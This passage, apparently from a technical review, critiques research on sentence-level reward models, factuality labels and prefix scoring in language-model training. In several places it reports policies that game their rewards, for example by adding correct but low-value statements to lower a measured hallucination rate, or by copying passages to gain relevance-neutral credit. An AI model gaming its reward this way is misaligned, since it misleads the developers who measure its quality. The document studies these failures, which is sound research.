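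The rewards conflict because they are added together. Suppose the policy adds a true but irrelevant sentence with no commas. With the standard weights, the sentence gains 0.5 for its facts and loses 0.3 for relevance, a net gain of 0.2 before the KL penalty and any change in completeness. Raising the relevance weight to 0.4 reduces the net gain to 0.1, and lowering it to 0.2 increases the net gain to 0.3. As this predicts, responses get shorter on average when the relevance weight is raised and longer when it is lowered.

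Removing one reward altogether made the conflict clearer. Without the relevance reward, average length on the development questions rose from 102 to 179 as the policy copied large parts of the passages. Without the factual reward, answers became short, direct and often false. For example, this policy gave about $2 billion as the cost of raising the wrecked cruise ship Costa Concordia, but in the passage that figure is the cost of the whole disaster, including compensation and scrapping.

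Wu and colleagues present the adjustable weights as an advantage, because developers can produce shorter or fuller answers for different users. But the error labels don't determine the right balance between the three rewards. Wu and colleagues searched for weights that let all three rise during training. A preference between whole answers, by contrast, already includes somebody's judgement of the trade-off.

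### Labels from a checking model

More recent work often replaces the annotators with a model that checks each sentence for hallucinations (false or unsupported statements). *Mask-DPO* (Gu, Zhang et al., 2025) applies such labels to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO makes the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one. Because the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its sentences, training can also reinforce a false sentence in the preferred response.

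Gu and colleagues sample several answers to each question and have a checking model, ANAH-v2, label every sentence. The answer with the highest share of true sentences becomes the preferred answer, and the one with the lowest becomes the rejected answer. They then mask the false sentences in the preferred answer and the true sentences in the rejected answer, so neither affects training.

Gu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 8,000 questions and tested it on 177 questions about other topics. The share of sentences that ANAH-v2 rated true rose from 49.2% to 77.5%. Ordinary DPO, without the mask, reached 68.4%, so the mask accounts for about 9 of the 28 percentage points gained. Because ANAH-v2 had also provided the training labels, they repeated the evaluation with a separate measure, FactScore. The score rose from 19.4% to 25.6%, a smaller gain of about 6 points, of which the mask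 contributed about 2.

They also tested the policy on 183 requests for biographies, a task outside the training domain. Its FactScore rose from 30.3% to 39.4%. The average answer had fewer false facts (15.2, down from 31.6) but also fewer correct ones (12.2, down from 16.8). FactTune, a DPO method that uses factuality labels for whole responses, scored 38.0% and averaged 15.9 correct facts per answer, so a reader who wants a full biography might prefer its answers.

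Gu and colleagues did not use ANAH-v2 to evaluate the biographies because it had not been trained on that task. The result therefore shows that the policy transfers to some extent, but not that the checker's labels do. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) tested a different kind of checker, which works from a language model's internal activations, and found that every method did no better than random outside its training distribution.

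In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained small reasoning models to answer questions from supplied texts. A checking model, HHEM-2.1, labels each reasoning sentence as faithful or unfaithful to the text. When the final answer is right, faithful sentences get +1 and unfaithful ones −1, before any penalties for repetition. When the answer is wrong, all the reasoning gets −1. The researchers also cut the reasoning just before an unfaithful sentence and have the policy continue from there, which produces two responses that share an opening and then diverge.

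Compared with human labels on 200 responses, HHEM-2.1 had a precision of 86% and a recall of 83%. If these figures refer to unfaithful sentences, about one in seven of the sentences it flagged was faithful, and it missed about one in six of the unfaithful ones. This is accurate enough to be useful, but it leaves considerable noise in the rewards.

The table gives averages over five question-answering datasets for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Faithfulness is the share of final answers that a judge model rates as supported by the text, and accuracy measures how much the final answers overlap with the reference answers.

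| Training | Faithfulness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2% | 44.9% |
| Reward for the final answer only | 77.3% | 38.7% |
| Full method | 79.8% | 62.3% |
| Full method without resampling | 67.2% | 54.3% |

Without resampling, the sentence rewards raised accuracy but barely changed faithfulness. The labels seem to help faithfulness mainly by identifying where to cut the reasoning. Nie and colleagues did not report results for resampling without sentence rewards, so the separate contribution of the rewards is unclear.

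The policy also improved on school mathematics problems, a task other than answering questions from texts. Its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 75.6% to 85.8%, compared with 79.2% for training on final answers only. Nie and colleagues attribute the improvement to the removal of unfaithful statements. But these problems have no source text to be faithful to, and less repetitive reasoning could also explain the improvement.

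Researchers disagree about what to do when a sentence's label conflicts with the quality of the whole response. In *The Hallucination Dilemma*, Li and Ng (2025) use a language model to label each reasoning sentence +1 if the evidence supports it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it and 0 if the evidence does neither. They reverse the training signal for sentences whose label conflicts with the result for the response.

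| Method | False sentence in a good response | True sentence in a bad response |
|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | Ignored | Ignored |
| Li and Ng | Penalised | Rewarded |
| Nie and colleagues | Penalised | Penalised |

Rewarding a true sentence in a failed answer preserves sound reasoning, but it can also encourage true statements that don't help solve the problem. The choice may matter less than this tradeoff suggests, because when Nie and colleagues ran Li and Ng's method on the same model, it reached 69.5% faithfulness and 54.2% accuracy, close to the results of Nie and colleagues' own method without resampling.

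### Steps in a chain of reasoning

Li and Ng, and Nie and colleagues, use checkers that work much like process reward models. Labels for those models come from manual annotation or a search over possible continuations, and Qiu and colleagues point out that both are difficult when correctness is ambiguous.

In a simple version of the search, the policy continues from a step several times, and the label depends on how often it reaches the known answer. If six of eight continuations succeed, the step might get a label of 0.75. The label measures whether the policy can still reach the answer, so a false step can get a high label if the policy often recovers from it.

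Small models often appear to recover from a faulty step in this way, or to give answers that never depended on it. On questions about news articles, Nie and colleagues found that 67.4% of the 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers were faithful to the article, but only 6% of its chains of reasoning had no unfaithful sentence. Many of the unfaithful sentences had little to do with the answer. Counting only the sentences that most influenced the answer raised the 6% to 39.1%, still far below the 67.4% for answers.

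A correctness label would not penalise an irrelevant sentence, such as "My cousin owns a bakery" in an answer about stale bread, if it is true. To cover more of what people want, Li, He and colleagues (2025), in *2D-DPO*, had GPT-4o score each sentence for helpfulness, correctness, safety, completeness and clarity. Using all five scores instead of helpfulness alone raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 31.1% to 31.5% for one model and from 31.8% to 32.1% for another. These differences are too small to show that the extra labels helped.

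### What sentence labels leave out

Sentence labels remove much of the ambiguity in sentence scores inferred from whole-response preferences. If annotators mark the bakery sentence as irrelevant, a reward model that gives it a positive score incurs a loss, whatever scores it gives the other sentences. But a label of +1 or −1 doesn't show how good or bad a sentence is. A wrong date in a biography and a wrong dose in medical advice would both get −1 unless annotators also rated severity.

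Omissions are harder to label. Removing "Do not put it in the fridge" from the bread answer makes it less useful, but the labels on the remaining sentences could stay the same. A policy rewarded for its share of true statements can therefore gain by leaving out anything uncertain. It can also gain by adding statements that are easy to get right. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), on a model for medical consultations, describes how a policy can lower its measured hallucination rate by adding correct but low-value statements without fixing the original errors. Nie and colleagues found a similar problem in reasoning that repeatedly restated the same facts about two film directors, so they added a penalty for sentences that closely resemble earlier ones.

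*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) addresses the problem by adding rewards for detail and relevance to the reward for factual precision. Both are needed, because a policy rewarded only for precision and detail can score well by giving accurate, detailed answers to a different question. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) instead gives the whole response a single pass-or-fail reward for factuality. When it used a more graded factuality score for comparison, training had to stop at 1,000 steps, half the usual number, to avoid losses on tests of general usefulness.

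Labels on individual sentences can also miss problems with the order of sentences. Swapping two steps of a recipe may ruin it while leaving every sentence true and relevant. Wu and colleagues let annotators mark incoherent text, but incoherence made up only about 1% of the marked errors, too few examples to teach a reward model much about order.

Their annotators also compared whole answers from the policy trained on error labels with those from the policy trained on preferences. The first policy had done better on all three kinds of error, yet the annotators preferred its answers on only 61 of the 200 questions (30.5%) and the other policy's on 49 (24.5%), with ties on the remaining 45%. That difference could easily arise by chance.

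## Accuracy on new tasks and new kinds of data

Qiu and colleagues claim in their title that a sentence-level reward model can generalise better. They base this on a 2.7-point lead in average accuracy over the response-level model on RewardBench, but the lead is very uneven across the benchmark's four categories.

### Accuracy by category

The table gives the accuracy of each model in per cent, with the number of correctly ranked pairs in brackets.

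| Category | Pairs | Response-level | Token-level | Sentence-level | Gain over response-level, in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | 92.18 (330) | 94.69 (339) | 94.97 (340) | 10 |
| Chat-hard | 456 | 60.96 (278) | 55.70 (254) | 61.84 (282) | 4 |
| Safety | 740 | 77.03 (570) | 70.68 (523) | 77.16 (571) | 1 |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | 81.83 (1,171) | 84.42 (1,208) | 88.89 (1,272) | 101 |
| Average accuracy, total pairs | 2,985 | 78.00 (2,349) | 76.37 (2,324) | 80.72 (2,465) | 116 |

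Most of the gain comes from reasoning, where the sentence-level model leads the response-level model by 7.1 points and the token-level model by 4.5. The average weights all four categories equally, so one chat pair counts as much as four reasoning pairs, but reasoning still accounts for about two thirds of the 2.7-point gain over the response-level model, and chat for about a quarter. The sentence-level model ranks 116 more pairs correctly than the response-level model, 101 of them in reasoning and 15 among the 1,554 pairs in the other three categories.

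The token-level model does well on chat and reasoning but scores more than five points below the response-level model on chat-hard and more than six points below it on safety. The sentence-level model matches or beats both baselines in every category, which is the best support in these results for treating the sentence as a compromise between the token and the full response.

Two figures in the table differ from the paper's bar chart, which shows 92.30% for the response-level model on chat and 77.24% for the sentence-level model on safety. Neither of the chart's figures corresponds to a whole number of correct answers. With 358 chat pairs, for example, 330 correct answers give 92.18% and 331 give 92.46%. The table's values correspond to whole numbers and reproduce the averages printed in the chart.

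Given this correction, it is odd that the variant called DA, which takes differences and combines them with a plain average, has exactly the same scores as the response-level model in the paper's detailed results (92.18, 60.96, 77.03 and 81.83). Two separately trained networks would be very unlikely to rank the same number of pairs correctly in all four categories. Qiu and colleagues argue that DA degenerates into a response-level model, so they may have entered that model's results for DA. If they did, the matching scores are not evidence that DA degenerates in practice, and nobody has measured how accurate DA is when it divides by the number of sentences.

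### What the reasoning pairs contain

RewardBench's reasoning category has 984 pairs of programs and 447 pairs of solutions to mathematics problems. The program pairs cover 164 problems, each in six programming languages, and consist of a correct program and one with a bug. Most of the category is therefore code, where the idea of a sentence is hardest to apply. A unit of code could be a line, several lines or an arbitrary fragment, depending on where the segmenter cuts.

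A sentence-level model could plausibly do better at comparing a correct program with a buggy one. The two may differ by a single character, such as a "less than" sign where the problem needs "greater than". A response-level model has to detect that difference from the network's state at the last token, perhaps twenty lines later. A sentence-level model also uses the state at earlier points, including one soon after the bug.

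The linear reward model that Liu and colleagues use to explain preference learning makes this more precise. The network turns a prompt x and an answer y into a list of numerical features φ(x, y), and the reward is a weighted sum of them, η · φ(x, y). The predicted preference depends only on

η · [φ(x, y_w) − φ(x, y_l)],

where y_w is the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one. Training can therefore determine the weights η only for features, or combinations of features, that differ between the two answers in some training pair. If the trace of a reversed sign has faded from the features by the last token, no choice of weights will recover it. A sentence-level model replaces φ(x, y) with a weighted mix of the features at the end of each sentence, so the trace only has to be present at one of those points. Real reward models learn the features along with the weights, and could learn to carry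 the trace to the end, but they would need enough training pairs in which it mattered.

The token-level model's results offer some support for this account. That model also uses scores from inside the response, and it ranks 37 more reasoning pairs correctly than the response-level model, although it is worse overall. Some of the gain may come from scoring at several points in the text, regardless of where they are. The remaining 64 pairs of the gain could come from the sentence boundaries, the learned weights or both.

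In each mathematics pair, the better answer is a reference solution written by a person, and the worse one is an incorrect solution generated by a language model. The two differ in style as well as correctness, so a reward model can rank many pairs correctly by preferring the style of the reference solutions. High accuracy on these pairs therefore may not show that the model can recognise a correct solution.

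The sentence-level model could also favour shorter solutions. A plain average can penalise long answers, and so can learned weights, because they also sum to one. Suppose a correct and an incorrect solution both end with a prefix score 2 points above the prompt's, and the score rises evenly from sentence to sentence. If the correct solution has four sentences, each adds 0.5, so the response scores 0.5 whatever the weights. If the incorrect one has eight, each adds 0.25, so the response scores 0.25. The shorter solution scores higher even though the network gave both complete texts the same prefix score. As with the plain average, training could correct for length, but UltraFeedback might not teach the model to do so for mathematics. Separate results for code and mathematics would show whether this matters, but Qiu and colleagues give only the combined figure.

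### How firm the comparison is

The reasoning gain is too large to be an accident of which pairs the benchmark includes. The response-level model ranks 260 reasoning pairs wrongly and the sentence-level model 159, a gain of 101. The standard error of that difference would be about 20 pairs even if the two models never failed on the same pair, which is the worst case for noise. The true margin is smaller because the pairs are not all independent, since a reward model that misranks two programs in Python may well misrank their Java versions too. On chat, the same calculation gives a standard error of up to 7 pairs for a gain of 10, which is suggestive at best. The gains of 4 and 1 in the remaining categories are indistinguishable from zero.

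Training also introduces chance variation. A new output layer starts from random values and the training pairs arrive in a random order, so training the same reward model twice gives somewhat different accuracies. Qiu and colleagues report a single result for each model. Three or four runs of each would show how much of a 7-point gap could come from this randomness, and would matter even more for the smaller differences between their aggregation methods.

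Using identical settings can also favour one model over the other, because the best learning rate or length of training for the sentence-level model, with its extra output layers, may not be the best for the response-level baseline. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models under controlled conditions and found that more than one pass over the data can help, contrary to the usual advice. They also found that starting models from the same family produce reward models with different strengths, depending on their earlier training. Qiu and colleagues made only one pass, from one starting model. If a second pass helped the baseline more than the sentence-level model, the gap between them would shrink.

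Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they used only models of 8 billion parameters. Their results therefore can't show whether the sentence-level model's advantage would persist in larger models. The advantage might shrink, because a larger network may be better at carrying information about an early bug to the end of a program. Or it might persist, because the preference label is just as coarse for a large network as for a small one.

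There seems to be no widely known independent replication of the RewardBench result, or test of a sentence-level model in several languages. A multilingual test would be fairly easy to run, because Malik and colleagues list a multilingual version of the benchmark, M-RewardBench, among existing tests, and the segmenter that Qiu and colleagues chose was designed for many languages. Sentences hold more in some languages than in others, so a model trained on English could receive units of unfamiliar length even if the segmenter found every boundary correctly.

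### Who supplied the preferences

For each prompt in UltraFeedback, GPT-4 rated four responses from a varied pool of language models. Qiu and colleagues used a version that turns these ratings into preference pairs by matching the highest-rated response with one of the other three.

GPT-4's ratings probably agree with people's on most clear differences in quality, but all three reward models can learn any consistent bias in those ratings, such as higher ratings for longer or more elaborate answers. Scoring smaller units of text doesn't remove the bias, and could make it harder to notice by spreading the reward for elaborate writing over many sentences.

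Most of RewardBench, however, doesn't depend on GPT-4's preferences. For example, a program works or fails, and a mathematics problem has a right answer. Success on these pairs shows that a model trained on ratings of general instructions can generalise to tasks with objective answers, which is different from learning what people like. Malik and colleagues similarly distinguish benchmarks that measure correctness from those that measure agreement with a human or AI judge. They chose correctness for their own benchmark because preferences are subjective.

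Process reward models have the opposite transfer problem. A model trained on steps in mathematical arguments has learned to judge correctness, which is only part of what matters in legal reasoning or medical advice. Retraining the model for such tasks is also difficult, because they often lack the known final answer needed to label steps automatically. RewardBench would favour such a model, since its mathematics pairs come from a dataset that OpenAI built to train process reward models. Strong results there would be little evidence that the model can judge advice about storing bread or choosing a career.

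A reward model also can't generalise to a quality that its training data barely cover. *Probing Preference Representations* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested this by freezing finished reward models and training a small classifier on the features from which each model computes its reward. If the classifier can tell harmful answers from harmless ones, the features contain information about harm. The classifier was only 54.5% accurate with features from UltraRM-13B, which was trained partly on UltraFeedback, but 78.1% accurate with features from a chat model of the same size that Wang and colleagues trained as a baseline. The classifier for a second reward model also scored 54.5%, which suggests that both classifiers were simply choosing the more common label.

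The result is consistent with the safety row in the table above, where moving from responses to sentences changed the ranking of a net one pair. If the preference labels contain little information about safety, dividing them more finely will add little. Wang and colleagues' method would also suit sentence-level models. Applied at the end of each sentence, it could show whether the score reflects correctness, helpfulness or only length, all of which their tests cover.

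### Harder and different tests

RewardBench had become easy for the best reward models by 2025. Malik and colleagues found that leading models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2, which has 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. Some of the drop comes from the format, which requires the reward model to pick the one correct answer out of four. A model that ranked the correct answer above each wrong one 80% of the time, with independent errors, would rank it above all three only 51% of the time.

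Qiu and colleagues did not report results on RewardBench 2, probably because it appeared in June 2025, the same month they posted the last revision of their paper. Two of its six parts would be particularly informative. One is factuality, for which Malik and colleagues had language models write answers with subtle factual errors and kept those on which two AI judges agreed. If sentence-level models are good at detecting local mistakes, they should have an advantage on this part, which uses ordinary prose.

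The Ties subset covers questions with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A good reward model should score "red" and "green" about the same and put both well above any wrong answer. A sentence-level model might have trouble with a related case, in which two answers have the same content but split it into sentences differently. "Keep it in a closed bag at room temperature" and "Keep it in a closed bag. Keep it at room temperature" give the same advice, but averaging over sentences can score the second lower. Accuracy on pairs of good and bad answers would not show this.

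*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests generalisation in a different sense, namely whether a reward model can follow different users' preferences for the same task. Li also proposed the idea behind Qiu and colleagues' sentence-level model. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four acceptable responses in clearly different styles, varying in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure, and then wrote a prompt to suit each response. For example, a terse formal definition of armed robbery answers a request for a precise legal definition, and a chatty one answers a request to explain the term at a workshop for teenagers. The better answer to one prompt is a worse answer to another, so a reward model that applies one fixed standard of quality cannot rank the responses correctly for every prompt.

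The best of the 24 reward models that Zhou and Li tested ranked 69.97% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. When a model had to rank the right response above all three others, the best result was 49.27%. Their main results cover models that score complete responses, language models prompted to act as judges, and policies trained by DPO, but no sentence-level models. It isn't obvious that a sentence-level model would do better, because it might detect a sentence that is too technical for a teenager, but whether a response is too long depends on the whole response.

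The reasoning category in this benchmark also measures something different from RewardBench's. Zhou and Li checked that the mathematics and code were correct, so all four responses are right and differ only in style. A 7-point gain at telling correct programs from buggy ones therefore gives no reason to expect a gain in this category. The models that output a single number did worst on it.

The choice of benchmark greatly affects the results for four reward models of about 8 billion parameters, all of which score complete responses. The figures are percentages.

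| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Pairs in RMGAP |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 73.1 | 64.66 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 73.9 | 67.33 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 67.99 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 78.4 | 69.97 |

The third model scores 5.7 points higher than the fourth on RewardBench 2 but 2 points lower on RMGAP, so the better model on one benchmark is the worse one on the other. The evidence for sentence-level models comes from one benchmark, so it may not hold on others.

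The first and third models in the table have the same size and architecture, but Skywork trained the later one on far more preference pairs. The later model scores 11 points higher on RewardBench 2, including a rise from 62.8% to 77.6% in mathematics, and 3.3 points higher on RMGAP. These gains can't be compared directly with Qiu and colleagues' 2.7, because points on different benchmarks aren't equivalent, but they show that a response-level model can improve a great deal on reasoning without changing the unit it scores. More data and smaller units might also work well together, but if a response-level model learns to detect local errors from better data, the benefit of scoring sentences could shrink.

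### Accuracy and the quality of the policy

Developers care about a reward model's benchmark accuracy mainly because they hope it predicts the quality of the policy trained with that model. Reasonable evidence suggests that it does, roughly. In 2024, LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* compared reward models' benchmark results with people's votes on the language models trained with them. Among several measures of agreement with human preferences, plain accuracy predicted those votes best. Wang and colleagues report that their classifiers' scores correlate strongly with the quality of policies trained with PPO.

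Malik and colleagues found that scores on RewardBench 2 correlate strongly with results in best-of-N sampling, where the reward model chooses among complete answers, as it does in the benchmark. For PPO, they describe the benchmark only as a helpful signal. Performance can drop significantly if the reward model and the policy are built on different base models, so the top model on a leaderboard may be a poor choice for a particular policy. Qiu and colleagues trained a Llama 3.2 policy with a Llama 3.1 reward model, a favourable match, so their policy results may not hold for a policy from another family, even if the reward model's accuracy stays the same.

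A reward model's accuracy on one task can be a poor guide to its accuracy on another, even when the two are similar. Zhou and Li found that models with high accuracy on pairs were not always good at picking the best of four responses to the same prompt. This can happen because picking the best response depends on how a model's errors are distributed across prompts. Suppose two reward models each get 30 of 300 comparisons wrong, with three comparisons for each of 100 prompts. If the first gets all three wrong on 10 prompts, it still picks the right response on the other 90. If the second gets one wrong on each of 30 prompts, it picks the right response on only 70. RewardBench usually has one comparison per prompt, so it can't be used to distinguish such models.

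These correlations also come from groups of reward models that differ in many ways, often by large margins. A relationship that holds between models with 60% and 80% accuracy may be too weak to predict whether a model at 80.7% will train a better policy than one at 78.0%, particularly when most of the difference is in code and the policy will mainly answer everyday questions. Theoretical work supports this doubt by showing that a perfectly accurate reward model can be worse for training a policy than a less accurate one.

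Most of RewardBench's chat prompts come from AlpacaEval, which Qiu and colleagues also use to evaluate their policies. Malik and colleagues warn that reusing prompts can inflate the apparent link between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy. Judging by Qiu and colleagues' description of their data, neither the reward model nor the policy was trained on those prompts. But because the two benchmarks share prompts, agreement between them is still weaker evidence than agreement between benchmarks with separate prompts would be.

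RewardBench contains only complete answers. Accuracy on these at least measures the kind of score that a response-level model gives the policy in training, but a sentence-level model's rewards also depend on its scores for unfinished answers, which RewardBench doesn't test.

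## Scoring responses that are not finished

Differential rewards are computed from prefix scores, and only the last prefix is a complete response. The reliability of the other scores depends on how well the reward model handles unfinished text. Researchers disagree about how well ordinary response-level models do this. Qiu and colleagues say that these models give inaccurate signals for sentences, but methods that discard weak candidates partway through generation rely on the same models' prefix scores.

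### Why unfinished text is unfamiliar

The loss for a response-level model depends only on its output at the last token of each complete response. The network also computes features at every earlier token, but training shapes them only to help the final score. Scoring the response after "Keep it in a closed bag at room temperature." therefore applies the output layer at a point where it was not trained, to an unfinished text unlike the complete responses in the training data.

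The shift is larger for some prefixes than for others. The sentence about the closed bag could be a complete answer, and preference datasets contain short answers like it. But "There are three common causes." would lose most comparisons as a complete answer, so the model may give it a low score for a fault that the next sentence will fix.

A sentence-level model has less of this problem, because its loss includes the intermediate prefix scores. In the bread example, the two unfinished prefixes have a combined coefficient of 0.3 in the response score, more than the 0.2 for the complete response. The loss pushes all three scores up if the bread answer wins its comparison, and down if it loses. The first sentence's prefix score therefore changes because somebody preferred or rejected the whole response, even though nobody judged that sentence on its own.

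This makes prefixes familiar to the model, but the model still learns whatever prefix scores help it predict preferences between complete responses, and those scores may not assess the prefixes well. With other weights, the loss can even lower a prefix's score when the full response is preferred. Chen and colleagues avoid the problem by replacing sentences inside a complete response, so their reward model never scores a prefix.

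### Quality so far and expected final quality

A prefix score could measure the quality of the text so far, as if the response stopped there. Or it could measure the expected quality of the finished response, averaged over the ways the policy might continue:

V(x, prefix) = average of r(x, prefix + continuation), with continuations drawn from the policy.

Reinforcement-learning researchers call V a value function. The two measures agree on a complete response but can differ widely before the end.

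Suppose the prompt is "Is 91 a prime number?" and the response begins "Yes, 91 is prime." If it continues "Actually, 91 is 7 × 13, so it is not prime", it scores 0.6. For simplicity, any response without this correction scores −1. The table compares a policy that makes the correction three times in four with one that makes it once in eight.

| | Quality so far | Expected quality, frequent corrector | Expected quality, rare corrector |
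|---|---|---|---|
| After the wrong opening | −1.0 | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| After the correction | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Differential reward of the correction | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.4 |

For the frequent corrector, the correction scores four times as high under quality so far as under expected quality. Both scores are correct. Quality so far credits the sentence for repairing a serious error, while expected quality gives it less credit because this policy would probably have repaired the error anyway.

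Expected quality also depends on which policy finishes the response. If training makes a policy that rarely corrects its mistakes correct them often, the expected quality after the same wrong opening rises from −0.8 to 0.2. A reward model with fixed parameters can't adjust its score to match. Scoring only the quality of the text so far avoids this problem, but it undervalues openings such as "There are three common causes", which are useful only because of what follows.

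### Discarding weak candidates early

Best-of-N sampling uses most of its computation on responses that it discards. *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (Sun, Haider and colleagues, 2024) proposes starting with a very large batch of responses. Whenever the processor's memory is nearly full, the method scores the unfinished responses with an ordinary reward model and stops generating the lowest-scoring fraction.

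They motivated the method with 1,000 responses to one prompt, which asks how to hack into someone's bank account. They scored each response after 256 tokens and again at the end. The response with the best final score had a partial score of 2.92. Stopping every response that scored below 2.92 at 256 tokens would have saved about 85.5% of the tokens and kept the best response. This saving is an upper limit for that prompt, because nobody knows the right cutoff until the responses are complete. On 100 other prompts, they again found that partial and final scores were positively correlated, though they expect the strength of the correlation to vary by prompt.

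This kind of correlation is weaker evidence than it seems. The same reward model gives both scores, and the final text contains the partial text, so a mistake in the early score could recur in the final one. Comparisons by a separate judge are more informative. Sun and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to compare each method's answers with those from best-of-120.

| Policy | Win rate, best-of-3,840 | Win rate, speculative rejection |
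|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 76.13% | 69.42% |
| Llama-3-8B | 59.19% | 73.60% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 53.36% | 55.50% |

Speculative rejection did better with two of the three policies, on a single processor. The prefix scores were evidently good enough to keep strong candidates in the batch most of the time.

In *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the policy writes one segment at a time, ending each where the entropy of the next token is high. After each segment, an ordinary reward model scores the whole text so far. If the score is below a threshold, the system will probably discard the segment and sample another. This relies on an assumption stated in *TreeBoN* (2024), which describes a related search method, that high-reward prefixes lead to high-reward complete text when they end at a semantically complete point.

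With a Llama 7B policy, cascade sampling took 75.8 minutes to produce 100 responses, compared with 234.7 for best-of-20. GPT-4 rated the cascade responses 6.28 out of 10 and the best-of-20 responses 5.80. With a Mistral 7B policy, the ratings were 7.65 and 7.45. The reward model's score rose much more with Mistral, from 7.61 to 12.49, so most of that increase was not matched by a higher GPT-4 rating.

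Li and colleagues report that reward models were more accurate on prefixes ending at high-entropy points than on prefixes of fixed length, and that the scores at high-entropy points correlated more strongly with the final scores. When they ended segments at full stops instead, the GPT-4 rating was slightly higher (7.80, compared with 7.66 for entropy boundaries in the same test), but the policy used about 55% more computation. The end of a sentence therefore seems to be a reasonable place to score a response with an ordinary reward model when choosing between continuations.

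Li and colleagues go further and argue that a prefix score at such a point approximates the value function. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because a score that measured only the quality so far would also correlate with the final score, since a good first half makes a good whole more likely. To tell the two apart, they would need to sample many continuations of the same prefix and compare the average final score with the prefix score, particularly for prefixes like the wrong answer about 91.

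### Training on the first part of a response

Prefix scores can be informative only if the opening of a response helps predict which response people will prefer. *Shallow Preference Signals* (Qi et al., 2025) tested this by truncating both responses in every training pair and keeping the original label. The researchers trained ordinary reward models from Gemma 2B on the shortened pairs and tested them on RewardBench. The table gives overall accuracy in per cent by the share of each response they kept.

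| Training data | 100% | 50% | 40% | 33% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.85 | 75.88 | 76.35 | 70.00 | 69.92 |
| UltraFeedback | 73.91 | 73.27 | 71.94 | 70.18 | 63.55 |
| RLHFlow | 65.96 | 72.16 | 69.71 | 62.44 | 55.62 |
| SHP | 70.08 | 70.56 | 69.89 | 68.82 | 67.12 |

Keeping half of each response barely reduced performance, while keeping a quarter reduced it by 3 to 10 points. The pattern also holds for SHP, whose responses people wrote, so it isn't specific to text from language models. The opening is often enough to show whether a response answers the question, refuses it or misunderstands it.

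The apparent improvements from cutting are less convincing. The 6-point gain on RLHFlow comes almost entirely from reasoning, where accuracy jumped from 59.8% to 83.7%, and a single training run can't show whether such a jump would recur. In the UltraFeedback row, the four category scores for the model trained on full responses average 71.1%, not the reported 73.91%, while those for the model trained on half responses average 72.6%. If the category scores are right, cutting helped on this dataset too.

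These models learned from prefixes and then scored complete responses. A response-level model that supplies differential rewards has to score prefixes after learning from complete responses. Qi and colleagues come closer to that case in another experiment, which uses a policy trained by DPO in place of a reward model. They computed an implicit reward, the log-probability ratio between this policy and its SFT model, on shortened Skywork responses. Its agreement with the annotators was already high for the early part of the response and increased as more of the response was kept. Unlike an ordinary response-level model, however, the implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so it gives every prefix a score by construction.

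Qi and colleagues don't recommend replacing complete responses with short openings. They warn that training on openings may improve benchmark results while moving the model further from what people value. A reward model that relies on openings would miss a dangerous instruction in the last paragraph. It would also give the response that starts with the wrong answer about 91 little credit for correcting it later.

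### Tying a prefix to its continuations

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Intra-Trajectory Consistency for Reward Modeling*, explicitly adopt expected final quality. If the score of a prefix is the probability that the finished response will be a good one, it must equal the average of the scores one token later, weighted by the probability of each token:

r(prefix) = Σ P(v | prefix) · r(prefix + v),

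where the sum runs over every possible next token v. Suppose the language model gives the next token a probability of 0.95. The other tokens together contribute only 5% of the average, and all scores lie between 0 and 1, so adding the expected token can change the score by at most 0.05. After a token with a probability of 0.3, the score can change by up to 0.7. A large change should therefore happen only where the text takes a turn that the language model didn't expect.

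They build this into training with an extra loss that gives every prefix the label of its full response, "preferred" or "rejected". A prefix gets more weight if the next token was probable and if the neighbouring prefix's score already agrees with the label. The labels are crude, since a rejected response can start well. But if similar openings appear in many responses, some preferred and some rejected, the best-fitting score for such an opening reflects how often it leads to a preferred response. This score is close to a value function for the language models that generated the responses, but not for a policy that training later changes.

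With 40,000 training pairs and Gemma 2B, the extra loss raised average accuracy on RewardBench from 73.0% to 75.8%. The baseline was GRM, a response-level model trained with losses that regularise its internal features. Removing the next-token probabilities lowered accuracy only to 75.2%, while removing the agreement between neighbours lowered it to 73.5%. The probabilities are the part that comes from the equation, so the gain is weak evidence for the theory behind the method.

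Zhou and colleagues also tested the prefix scores more directly. They replaced the score at the last token with a weighted sum of the scores at the final tokens, this time using Llama 3 8B and a larger training set.

| Reward model | Average, last token only | Average, weighted sum | Reasoning, last token only | Reasoning, weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM | 86.3% | 86.8% | 89.0% | 91.2% |
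| With the consistency loss | 86.8% | 89.1% | 89.7% | 95.0% |

Prefix scores helped both models on reasoning, and helped the model with the consistency loss more. But the weight halves with each token back from the end, so the score of the complete response gets half of the total weight, and the scores at the last five tokens get about 97%. The test therefore shows that scores are useful when a response is a few tokens short of complete, but it gives almost no information about scores after the second of ten sentences.

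### When both claims can hold

Qiu and colleagues found that a policy trained on differences between a response-level model's prefix scores did worse overall than one trained on the ordinary response score. They inferred from this that prefix scores are poor for judging sentences. They did not measure the accuracy of the prefix scores, which could still be good enough for discarding weak candidates.

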